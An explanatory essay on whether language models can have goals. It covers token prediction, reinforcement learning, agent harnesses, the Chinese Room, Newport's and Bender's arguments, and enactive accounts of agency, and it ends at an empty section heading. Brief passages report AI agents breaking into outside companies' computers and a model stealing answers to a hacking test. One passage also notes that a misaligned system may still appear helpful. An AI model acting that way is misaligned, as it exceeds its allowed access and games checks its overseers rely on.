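# Can a language model have goals, and is AI a new species?

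## How language models are trained, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies now also give them tools and tasks. People disagree about whether such a system can have goals. Some think it only continues text. Others think it has goals in every sense that matters for predicting what it will do, and a few go further and call AI a new species or a new form of life. They disagree partly about how developers make these systems, and partly because they use "goal", "agent" and even "it" to mean different things.

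### Predicting the next token

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", to take an example from Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes

P(next token | text so far)

which reads "the probability of the next token, given the text so far". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the next round puts 0.77 on "the". A whole essay comes out this way, one draw at a time.

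Training starts from random weights, the numbers (over a trillion of them in the largest models) that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. Developers feed in text that people have already written. At each position the model gives its probabilities, and the training program looks up which token the text really has there. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) define it:

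loss = −log P(token that came next | text so far)

If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). At 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61, so the model is penalized heavily for giving the true token a very low probability. Since e to the power of 1.39 is about 4, a model with that average loss is about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the sum of the losses is minus the logarithm of the passage's probability. Lowering the loss therefore makes the texts that people wrote more probable under the model. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

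At this stage, the model's guesses never affect what it reads next, which matters to the argument about goals. Even after a bad guess, the next prediction starts from the real text, a practice called "teacher forcing" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A guess's only consequence for the model is the adjustment to its weights.

### From text to tasks

This stage produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". If given a question, it may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations. The model still predicts tokens, but now they are the tokens of a good reply to a request. This training also helps to shape the assistant character that users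 meet. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the program usually puts hidden text before it, such as a description of a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues from the combined text.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer and receives a score for it. The model does not need an existing text to match. In one version, people compare answers, developers train a second model to reproduce those preferences, and the second model supplies the scores. For mathematics and code, a checking program can supply them, and van Duijn and colleagues describe rewards as simple as +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. A common method samples several answers to the same problem, compares their scores, and makes the tokens in the better ones more probable. An early token in an answer matters only for how it contributes to the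 result.

Finally, developers put the model into an agent system. van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is ordinary code wrapped around the model. It assembles the input text, calls the model and carries out what the model writes. If the output contains a command to run a test, the harness runs the test, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task is finished. The model alone stores nothing between calls, so any memory of the task is in the growing text and the files the harness keeps.

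The leading models of 2026 have been through all of this training. "Next-token predictor" therefore accurately describes how they produce output and how their training began, but it leaves out much of what developers later trained them to do. In a base model, a probability of 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how likely human text is to continue with that word. After reinforcement learning, the probability also reflects which answers scored well.

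Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens and so cannot, say, reason. The inference fails because models also go through later training, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. But rejecting the inference does not show that a model can reason or has goals. A model that earned high rewards may have acquired something like a goal, or a very large collection of habits that happened to earn rewards. Only evidence about the trained model can distinguish between these possibilities.

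### Which "it"?

Suppose a firm sets up a coding agent to fix a bug, and someone asks whether it wants the bug fixed. "It" could refer to at least four things.

"The model" could mean the stored weights, a file of numbers. The same file serves many conversations at once, some with opposed aims, as when one user drafts a complaint while another drafts the reply to it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report three objections in *Where is the Mind?* to treating the model in this sense as the one we talk to: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits.

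Or it could mean one running copy, the model as it works through one conversation. Usually this copy isn't tied to a single machine. One step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations in parallel. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation, on whatever hardware, though they also take seriously two views that bring in personas. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties what he calls "quasi-agents" to the thread of the conversation, which can continue even if one model replaces another partway through.

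The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also carries forward the results of its earlier internal processing. In Llama 3 70B, which they estimate is at most a twentieth the size of frontier models, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). But anyone with the transcript and the weights could recompute the contents of those channels, which gives Birch a possible reply.

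A third candidate is the character, the speaker the text portrays. An assistant character may want the bug fixed in roughly the way Hamlet wants revenge. Many running copies can portray the same character, and one copy can portray several.

The last of these is the agent system, which combines the model, harness, memory and task. In the remark "it is trying to fix the bug", "it" probably refers most naturally to this system, since the system includes the task and the harness keeps calling the model until the tests pass. An engineer could swap in a different model midway, and the system might carry on with the same job.

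*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, reports a finer division into six, which adds the collective and the lineage to versions of these four. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes to tell one AI agent from another by continuity in the pursuit of goals. If that is right, the questions of which thing "it" is and whether that thing has goals have to be answered together.

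### Goals, agents and aboutness

In the broadest sense, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps directing its behaviour towards as circumstances change. If one route is blocked, the system takes another. The dispute is over what else a goal requires.

"Agent" has a minimal sense and a more demanding one. In computer science, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) points out that an electric door does this too. Some engineering definitions require a little more. The standard one in reinforcement learning adds goals about the state of the environment, according to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), which also quotes a 1995 complaint that the word defies any agreed definition.

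Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, on which an agent can act intentionally, and a standard theory, which adds that an act is intentional when the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil put it more simply by saying that some things are *up to* an agent. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes the glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Millière and Buckner report one position in between, held by Patrick Butlin. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to reach a goal over several steps, and reserves "desire" for systems that also reason from their goals and have learned a coherent set of them.

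The thick sense relies on the idea of intentionality, which is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. The term is misleading because intentionality has no special connection to doing things on purpose. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people use them that way, so their intentionality is derived. Intentionality is intrinsic, or "original", when it doesn't depend on anyone else's use or interpretation.

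Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, use a vending machine to explain what "derived" means. The machine, built in the United States, goes into a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. If its owners ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa was for some years made from the same stock as the quarter, the local coin puts it into the same state. That state now counts as detecting balboas, and an American quarter counts as a fake, because the owners want something different from the machine, although nothing inside it has changed. On this line of thought, a chess computer's goal of winning is derived in the same sense, and perhaps any goal of a language model is too, in that it would belong to the people who built or instructed the system. Dennett and Haugeland find the thought persuasive but say that it "is not really an argument". They see more promise in denying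 that human minds have any special, original kind of aboutness either.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a company

A thermostat has a goal in the broad sense, because it keeps a room at 20 degrees when the weather changes or someone opens a window. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI call a thermostat an agent, but it focuses instead on systems that represent possible actions, assess their consequences and choose between them. A thermostat does none of these things, and its target is clearly derived, since anyone can change it by turning the dial.

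A bacterium swims towards sugar, though no designer gave it that target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues credit it with "minimal agency" and an intrinsic goal, its own continued existence, which it does not have to represent. Under the standard theory, the bacterium is not an agent unless we attribute beliefs and desires to it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also exclude it, because single-celled organisms seem to react from dispositions shared by their kind rather than from what each has learned. In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) thinks the mistake is to assume that agency requires cognition, since this forces us to call bacteria mere automata or credit them with full-blown cognition.

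A company sets a sales target, hires, borrows and changes suppliers, and it may keep doing so after every founder has left. Unlike a bacterium, it writes its goals down. But it has no metabolism, and philosophers of collective agency still argue over whether a group has any agency beyond that of its members. Someone who thinks agency requires metabolism will count the bacterium as an agent but not the company, while someone who asks whether talk of beliefs and plans helps explain the behaviour may conclude the opposite. An AI agent system has a written task, records and replaceable parts, so it looks more like the company than the bacterium. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends heavily on the definition chosen, even before anyone examines a model.

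Having goals is also different from being conscious or alive. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately build their account of agency without requiring either. (They concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that an artificial agent might be possible.) Millière and Buckner likewise hold that limited agency in a system would not entail consciousness. Some philosophers do tie agency to life, but they have to argue for that claim, because the meaning of the word "goal" does not settle it.

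The dispute involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether a language model, in any of the four senses of "it", has goals. This matters for safety because good behaviour alone is weak evidence that a system has the right objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful if helpfulness serves that objective. The second question is whether AI is a species, as some people said in 2026. That has more to do with descent than with purpose, since a fern belongs to a species but does not plan. The third is whether to expect AI systems to seek resources, such as money or computing power, as a means to other ends. Having a goal, at least in the broad sense, is not enough to produce this behaviour. A company works hard to secure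 its funding, but a thermostat maintains a set temperature without doing anything to secure its electricity supply.

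## The view that a text predictor has no goals of its own

Many people conclude that language models have no goals because of how the models work. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft calls them "sequence completion engines", and the idea behind such phrases is that something that completes sequences doesn't want anything. There are at least four arguments for this view, based on how developers train a model, where its words get their meaning, what stays fixed after training, and how readers react to fluent text.

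### What training rewards

The crude argument, that a system built to predict text can do nothing else, is the redescription fallacy again. A better argument is that prediction training doesn't reward preferences about the future. During that training, a model's output can't change the text that comes next, because someone has already written it. A thirsty animal can get water by walking to the river, but a base model that preferred chess would gain nothing by making chess more probable in its predictions. It would only predict worse, and training would correct the error. Training therefore tends to remove any such preference that affects the output. On this view, any purposes in the text come from the people who wrote the training data, much as the purposes in a recorded speech come from the speaker.

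Prediction also takes up much of a model's training. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) conjectures that prediction training shapes a model's basic nature more than the later instruction training does, because it lasts much longer. That conjecture was about the models of 2023, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning.

The reply to this view is that a training objective determines which outputs are rewarded but not how the model produces them. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and that completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A model could lower its loss on such text by calculating or by memorising, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two. The researchers add that "it only predicts tokens" can explain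 away a mental state only if it competes with the mental explanation and is the better explanation. Often the two are compatible, just as an account of the neurons that raise someone's arm is compatible with her wanting to ask a question. "It only predicts tokens" is also consistent with any output, so it doesn't help predict what a model will do.

They do accept that some explanations of this kind succeed. A model that has read millions of human reports of experience could produce such reports whether or not it had any experience. For the same reason, a chatbot's statement that it wants something is poor evidence that it does.

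Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". Suppose one model can answer questions about baseball and another can give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. They add that if we had to use the lowest-level description, we could equally say that the model just multiplies numbers. In their account, developers adjusted the number-crunching until it predicted text, which made it a predictor, and then adjusted the predictor until it answered questions. They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and moulds. The argument succeeds against "just", but it shows only that a model can acquire a new function, and Play-Doh acquired one without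 having any goals.

The usual comparison is between training and evolution, and Scott Alexander develops it at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Natural selection favoured whatever helped organisms survive and reproduce, yet it produced people who do mathematics without thinking of either, and monks who take vows of celibacy. A process that selects for one thing can therefore produce creatures that pursue another, so we can't infer how a model works from its training objective alone. The comparison isn't evidence that prediction training has produced goals, because selection also produced organisms without them, such as moss.

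Alexander himself concedes that the comparison is "slightly off", because it mixes two levels. In his scheme the counterpart of evolution is the AI company, which designs the learner. The counterpart of token prediction is the brain's habit of learning by predicting what the senses will deliver next, which neuroscientists call predictive coding. This correction helps him against people who say that models can't reason, since on this theory people learned to add partly through prediction as well. On goals it hurts him. A brain that did nothing but predict could forecast a tiger's bite perfectly and have no reason to run. Evolution supplied hunger and fear too, and a base model has no obvious counterpart to them. (Some theorists treat a drive as a kind of built-in prediction, such as that of being fed, but evolution still has to build it in.)

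Another mismatch is that selection favoured animals that pursued food because the pursuit changed what happened to them, whereas a base model's guesses change nothing. Reinforcement learning removes much of this difference, because the model now acts and the outcome determines its score. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber describe a formal match between reinforcement learning and selection. If we treat the weight on each response as its share of a population and its reward as its fitness, successful responses spread in the same way as fitter types. They have next-token prediction in mind, but the match is closer for the reinforcement learning that comes after it.

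Reinforcement learning also counts against this argument. If the training objective determined a system's goals, a model rewarded for fixing bugs would have the goal of fixing bugs. Someone could correctly reply that the model may only have learned habits that happened to score well. But that would mean the training objective doesn't determine a system's goals, and the same would apply to a model trained to predict text.

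### Borrowed meaning and the Chinese Room

Even if training has produced a mechanism that reliably steers a system towards fixing a bug, someone can still deny that the goal belongs to the system by arguing that none of its states is really about bugs. This objection goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. When people outside pass in questions, he matches the characters' shapes against the rules and passes back other characters, which readers take for a native speaker's answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their shape is never enough for understanding.

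The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, work entirely in his head and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, whose understanding he doesn't share. Neither side has persuaded the other much. Much of the story's force comes from how things seem to the man, and it isn't clear why that should matter more than how things seem to a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain.

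The Chinese Room argument is about understanding, but it bears on goals because wanting a bug fixed seems to require some state that is about the bug. Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) builds on Searle's argument. A person who looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog when there isn't one is mistaken. A thermometer that wrongly reads 22°C has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet likens language models to the thermometer. They learn how tokens relate to other tokens, but he holds that nothing ties those tokens to the world for the system itself. Some models also take in images and sound, but he argues that text still dominates their output and that they often describe things that aren't there. This may show that their contact with the world is poor, but it doesn't show that they have none.

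Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he says requires an agent that makes commitments. In his view, commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take an action as one's own. A person who breaks a promise can recognise the failure and answer for it, but someone who injures another person during an epileptic seizure has made no commitment and bears no blame. A model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, and Keshet says it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

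Keshet adds that random sampling doesn't supply the missing choice. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" had a probability of 0.44. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales them to add up to one, which raises "all" to about 0.58. With "greedy decoding", the program always takes the most probable word, here "all". Keshet is surely right that raising the temperature doesn't give the model free will. But this does little to support his argument, because an engineer can turn the randomness off and the agent may still fix the bug. If there is no choice in the system, the reason has to lie in how the network arrives at the probabilities.

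He writes that developers don't use sampling during training. That is true of the prediction stage, but in reinforcement learning the model samples whole answers and training makes the better ones more likely. His description of models as learners of statistical patterns in language therefore leaves out the stage most likely to produce goals.

Keshet also answers four objections. One comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the view that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so predicts its behavior well. Keshet replies that predictive success doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system itself. But Dennett denies that there is any further fact about whether beliefs are meaningful in this way, in people or in machines. Keshet's reply therefore restates the disagreement, and he offers no independent test for when a state is meaningful to the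 system that has it.

Keshet's answer to functionalism is weaker. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't prove that a system's states mean anything to it. That would be a good reply to a behaviourist, but functionalists care about internal organisation, and they think that having a meaningful state consists in having the right organisation. To answer them, he would have to show either that models lack this organisation or that organisation is never enough. The first is an empirical question about trained models, and the second is Searle's conclusion, which is the claim in dispute.

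Keshet's argument is better when he turns to compatibilism, because he at least specifies what he thinks is missing. Compatibilism is the view that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it, provided that the causes respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this view but says that models don't respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern what they do. However, "statistical" describes how the network came to compute what it computes, and a mechanism formed this way might still respond to reasons. A coding agent that drops a patch when a test fails and keeps it when the test passes responds to reasons in a minimal sense. Keshet requires more than this. The system must recognise a reason as a reason, which leads back to intrinsic intentionality.

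The remaining objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments, as moral agents do. Keshet replies that models reproduce learned patterns of language without taking a stance on what they assert, and he gives the inconsistent promises as an example. But the two promises may come from separate conversations. In that case, they are evidence that the stored weights are not a single agent, but not clearly evidence that each running copy isn't one.

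Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, not much follows about goals. A dog can want food without bearing moral responsibility or making promises. Only the premise about intrinsic intentionality could rule goals out, and only for someone who thinks that a goal has to be intrinsic. In the broad sense of "goal", even a thermostat has one.

### A network that stays the same

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *When it Comes to AI* that a language model can't experiment, plan, learn or want anything, because it has no ongoing computation and no model of the world that it can update. Once trained, he says, the model is static, and the same unchanging network produces every word of every response. He was answering the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had said on a podcast that a language model, like a baby, runs little experiments to find out what to say if it wants certain things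 to happen.

He develops this in a podcast episode, *AI Reality Check* (2026). When a program asks a language model for a plan, the model treats the request as the opening of a story and writes a plausible continuation. A person making a plan would check each step against the goal and the rules. On Newport's account the model does neither, and so its plans go wrong in ways that look like scheming. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, written after AI agents broke into outside companies' computers in 2026, he applies the same diagnosis to agent systems. Running one unsupervised for days, he writes, is like strapping a weedwhacker to a dog and hoping that it tidies the garden. (The comparison is an odd one for his purpose, since a dog that jumps a fence usually wants something on the other side.)

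Newport is right that the weights normally don't change during use. The text does, though, because the harness keeps adding results to it. The network is a fixed rule for getting from the text to the output, and the text contains what the system has found out so far. Suppose a coding agent suspects that a bug comes from a date format. It writes a test, the harness runs it, the test passes, and the agent drops the suspicion and looks elsewhere. This is a small experiment in the ordinary sense, because the result changes what the system does next, without changing any weights. People with severe amnesia also give some reason to doubt that wanting needs lasting change, since they may form no new long-term memories and still want things like food.

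Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026) supplies most of this reply. He explains that a model which writes out its reasoning can use the growing text to store intermediate results, and that the harness puts a record of earlier steps into each new prompt. He could respond that the harness does the remembering and checking, while the model still only finishes stories. He says something close to this about coding agents, which he thinks do fairly well because ordinary software can compile the code, run the tests and prompt the model to try again. But the harness doesn't determine what to try next. In the example, the harness reported that a test had passed and the model's output then changed the direction of the search, so both contributed to the result. The argument therefore works for the stored weights but has much less force for the agent system.

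Newport's own account can't depend only on the fact that a language model's weights are fixed. He contrasts language models with Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, which he praises for using an explicit planning engine. But Cicero's trained networks don't change during a game either. Newport values the part of Cicero that compares possible moves with an aim. We need experiments on planning to find out whether anything inside a language model does a similar job, because we can't infer the answer from its fixed weights.

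Newport's "story" account is most convincing for a base model, whose plans only have to look plausible. It is less convincing for a model rewarded for working code, which has had to produce plans that work. Newport thinks this later training is too crude to instil human norms, and he may be right, but norms and goals are different. He imagines a model that steals the answers to a hacking test because theft is a plausible next step in the text. A system pursuing a high score with no regard for the rules would also steal them, so the theft alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

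### Text without a speaker

A language model's output may sound purposeful only because readers attribute a purpose to it. The linguist Emily Bender has argued this for years, and the best-known version of her argument is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru and others. When people talk, they mean to convey something, and they keep track of what the other person knows and believes. Readers bring the same habits to any text in their language, so they imagine an author even when there is none. A language model's training data contains only the form of language and "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". The paper calls the model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together forms according to how they tend to combine, and argues that the coherence readers find is "in the eye of the beholder".

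Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues discuss a similar example from Hilary Putnam alongside Bender's argument. An ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and meant nothing by the line, so it is a portrait only to whoever looks at it.

In slides from 2024, *Meaning making with artificial agents*, Bender still allowed artificial agents "at best limited capacity for communicative intent" and said that some language systems have none. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. She traces it to a 1955 funding proposal and argues that it has never named a coherent set of technologies. In her view, protein-folding programs, chess programs and chatbots are separate systems built for different purposes, and grouping them under one name creates the illusion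 of a single thing that can learn flexibly. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that these systems make mistakes or answer questions.

This is a good reason not to ask whether "AI" in general has goals, but a weaker reason not to ask whether a particular coding agent with one task does. The phrase "built for separate purposes" also describes the field as a whole better than it describes a language model, since a single model may translate, write code and play chess at a basic level.

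Plenty of evidence shows that people see minds too readily. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe an animation by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. They also discuss ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, to which users attributed understanding because of rather superficial cues. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the same tendency with language models, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that the impression lasts with a modern model, whereas it soon wears off with ELIZA. This reply is weak because, as Freire and colleagues point out, a better imitation would also make the impression last longer.

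A known tendency to error makes the impression poor evidence but doesn't show that it is false, just as seeing faces in clouds doesn't mean that every face we see is imaginary. The argument is therefore a reason to set the impression aside and look for other evidence, and agent systems provide some. Coherence may be in the eye of the beholder, but an observer can check whether the tests pass after an agent has edited the code. When an agent finds its first route blocked and reaches the same result by another, an observer can record that without reading the agent's prose.

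A lack of communicative intent also doesn't by itself show a lack of goals. For philosophers who follow Paul Grice, a speaker with communicative intent means to produce a belief in a hearer, and means the hearer to recognise that intention. A cat stalking a bird has a goal but no intentions of this kind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that chatbots don't have them either, partly because their training rewards suitable replies, and a suitable reply isn't just one that the audience understands or believes. The paper still holds that their output is meaningful. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also starts from the view that chatbots lack these intentions, and treats our dealings with them as a kind of fiction. Both disputes are about meaning, and either could be settled without deciding whether chatbots have goals.

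The premise about training data is also out of date. It described models that had learned from text alone, but developers now also reward models for replies that people prefer. This training could favour a model that keeps track of what its reader knows, but it could equally favour one that has learned which phrases please people, so the premise no longer settles the matter. Freire and colleagues, who share much of Bender's worry, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives. The term attributes goals to the system in the broad sense, but not human-like intentions.

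### What each argument needs

The argument from training is right only if learning to predict text leaves a model with nothing that works towards outcomes, and later training on tasks adds only habits. Research could show that both conditions hold. If they do, researchers would expect the model to fail when a familiar route to a result is blocked and it has to find a new one, and to find nothing inside the model that represents the result.

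Keshet's argument depends on three claims: there is a real difference between intrinsic and derived aboutness, a goal requires the intrinsic kind, and brains have that kind while networks of this sort can't. No experiment on a model bears on the first two claims, and a reader who rejects them will think his paper doesn't help settle the question of goals. Even a reader who accepts them needs an account of what brains have that gives their states a meaning of their own.

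Newport's argument works only if "it" refers to the weights alone or if wanting involves lasting change in the thing that wants. If neither holds, he could still claim that nothing in the whole loop compares steps with an aim. That claim can be tested, and it doesn't depend on whether the network is fixed.

Bender's argument applies to goals only if the only evidence for them is text that sounds purposeful, or if nothing can have a goal unless it can mean something by its words. The first condition holds for a chatbot that talks about its hopes, but much less often for an agent whose results someone can check. The second would imply that cats have no goals, since they don't use words.

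## The view that only self-maintaining beings can be agents

Keshet says that a thermometer's reading means nothing to the thermometer, but he doesn't explain what would make a state matter to the system that has it. The enactive tradition, a school of thought in biology and the philosophy of mind, offers an explanation. An organism has to keep working to stay alive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Enactivists think all goals come from this need. A language model doesn't have to do anything to keep existing, so on their view it has no goals of its own, even if it fixes bugs well.

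### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", for the process by which a system continuously produces the parts and boundary that keep it in existence. The usual example is a single cell, which Jaeger (2023) describes in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. Many of these molecules are useless until they fold into the right shape or join into larger structures such as membranes, which they do only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The cell maintains that chemistry by using transport proteins to move nutrients and salts in and waste out through its membrane. Metabolism, in turn, makes the membrane and the transport proteins. Each process depends on the others, so if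 one stops for long, they all stop.

A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while. But according to Jaeger, a cell, unlike a flame, uses energy to build structures, such as enzymes, which then direct energy into building more of them.

Sugar is neither good nor bad for a stone, but it is good for a bacterium, because without nutrients the cell can't maintain itself and falls apart. A chemical that dissolves the cell's membrane is bad for it. This doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, whereas in Dennett and Haugeland's example, the owners' wishes settled whether a vending machine had taken the right coin. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, its action can go well or badly for the bacterium itself.

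The step from self-production to value came later than the idea of autopoiesis. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* traces it to a 2002 paper by Varela and Andreas Weber, who drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, and finds an ambiguity in how enactivists have defined value and norms. One reason to doubt the step is that clean oil keeps an engine running, yet we don't conclude that the engine wants oil. Enactivists can reply that an engine doesn't produce itself, so the oil is good only for the engine's owner. But a critic can still accept that sugar keeps a cell going without accepting that the cell aims to keep going.

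### Three conditions for agency

The best-known enactive definition of an agent comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*. They looked at definitions from robotics, biology and computer science and found a common core, "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". They drew three conditions from this phrase: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

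Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent also needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end. On this view, an agent must therefore define its own boundary, as a cell does when it makes its membrane. But the regress seems to show only that some individuals must exist without an observer's help, not that every agent must be one of them.

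Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity. The sun, for example, isn't doing anything when it rises. An agent doesn't have to supply the energy for what it does. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with small movements of its wings, yet gliding is surely something it does. Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt that statistics about which changes come first can establish whether a system is the source of an activity.

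The enactive account requires an agent to regulate its activity according to norms, a condition called normativity. This is partly because a movement can start within a system without counting as agency. For example, the tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease start in the patient's own body but serve nothing the patient needs or wants, so they presumably don't count. On this account, the norms come from what the system needs in order to continue. An agent is therefore a self-maintaining organisation that adjusts its interactions with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

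This definition doesn't mention metabolism, and Barandiaran and colleagues state that agency is not restricted to living organisms. The definition also has to cover people, who want many things that don't help them survive. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) therefore add a second level of self-maintenance. A person is also a network of habits that has its own norms and keeps itself going through action. In their account, a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper about GPT is maintaining an identity as a philosopher. This makes the theory more plausible for people, but "self-maintenance" now means something much looser than it did for the cell.

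### The conditions applied to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros test ChatGPT and similar systems against each condition. They find that these systems fail the individuality condition, because people build and maintain the model and set up the environment it runs in. The model isn't produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware.

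Reinforcement learning complicates this a little, because the model's own answers, once scored, change its weights. The finished model is therefore partly a product of what earlier versions wrote. But a training program makes those changes and developers choose the scores, so the process is very different from a cell making its own membrane.

ChatGPT also fails the normativity condition. An organism is always at risk of falling apart and has to act to prevent it, whereas nothing ChatGPT writes puts it in danger. Its standard of success during training, the loss or the reward, belongs to the people who run the training. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, though it can often find them when asked. This observation is out of date, since they themselves report that developers now build self-evaluation into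 reasoning models, and a coding agent that reads an error message will revise its code without anyone asking. They could fairly answer that the agent is still checking its work against somebody else's standard.

They call a model's output "purpose-structured" because models learn from text that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded" because later training keeps it within limits that people can accept. But they think the models lack any concern for whether the goal gets reached.

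They are less strict about interactional asymmetry, and say that language models meet it in part. A prompt starts the model, and each token then follows from the text so far. But each token also becomes part of the text the model reads next, so the model partly shapes the conditions it responds to, and the tools and memory of an agent system let it do more of this. Progress since then has affected this verdict more than the other two. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier treated a language model as a dependent part of a "collaborative agent" made up of the model and its user, since the user had to supply good prompts and correct the results. This description fits the chatbots of 2023 better than an agent that works for hours on one instruction.

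Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an operation, a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end, from an action, whose end belongs to whoever performs it. A person and a machine can both translate a letter, but in their view only the person acts. They therefore classify a language model as an automaton, though an unusual one because it can hold a conversation. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and also a "library-that-talks", because it lets people converse with a huge body of human writing. On their account, the user's sense of talking to someone is a real experience, even though there is no agent at the other end.

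Barandiaran and Almendros also object to the phrase "stochastic parrot". They think it understates what the models can do and is unfair to parrots, which are living agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called these systems agency without intelligence, but Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to say that the models contain collective human intelligence without agency.

### Stakes and mimicry

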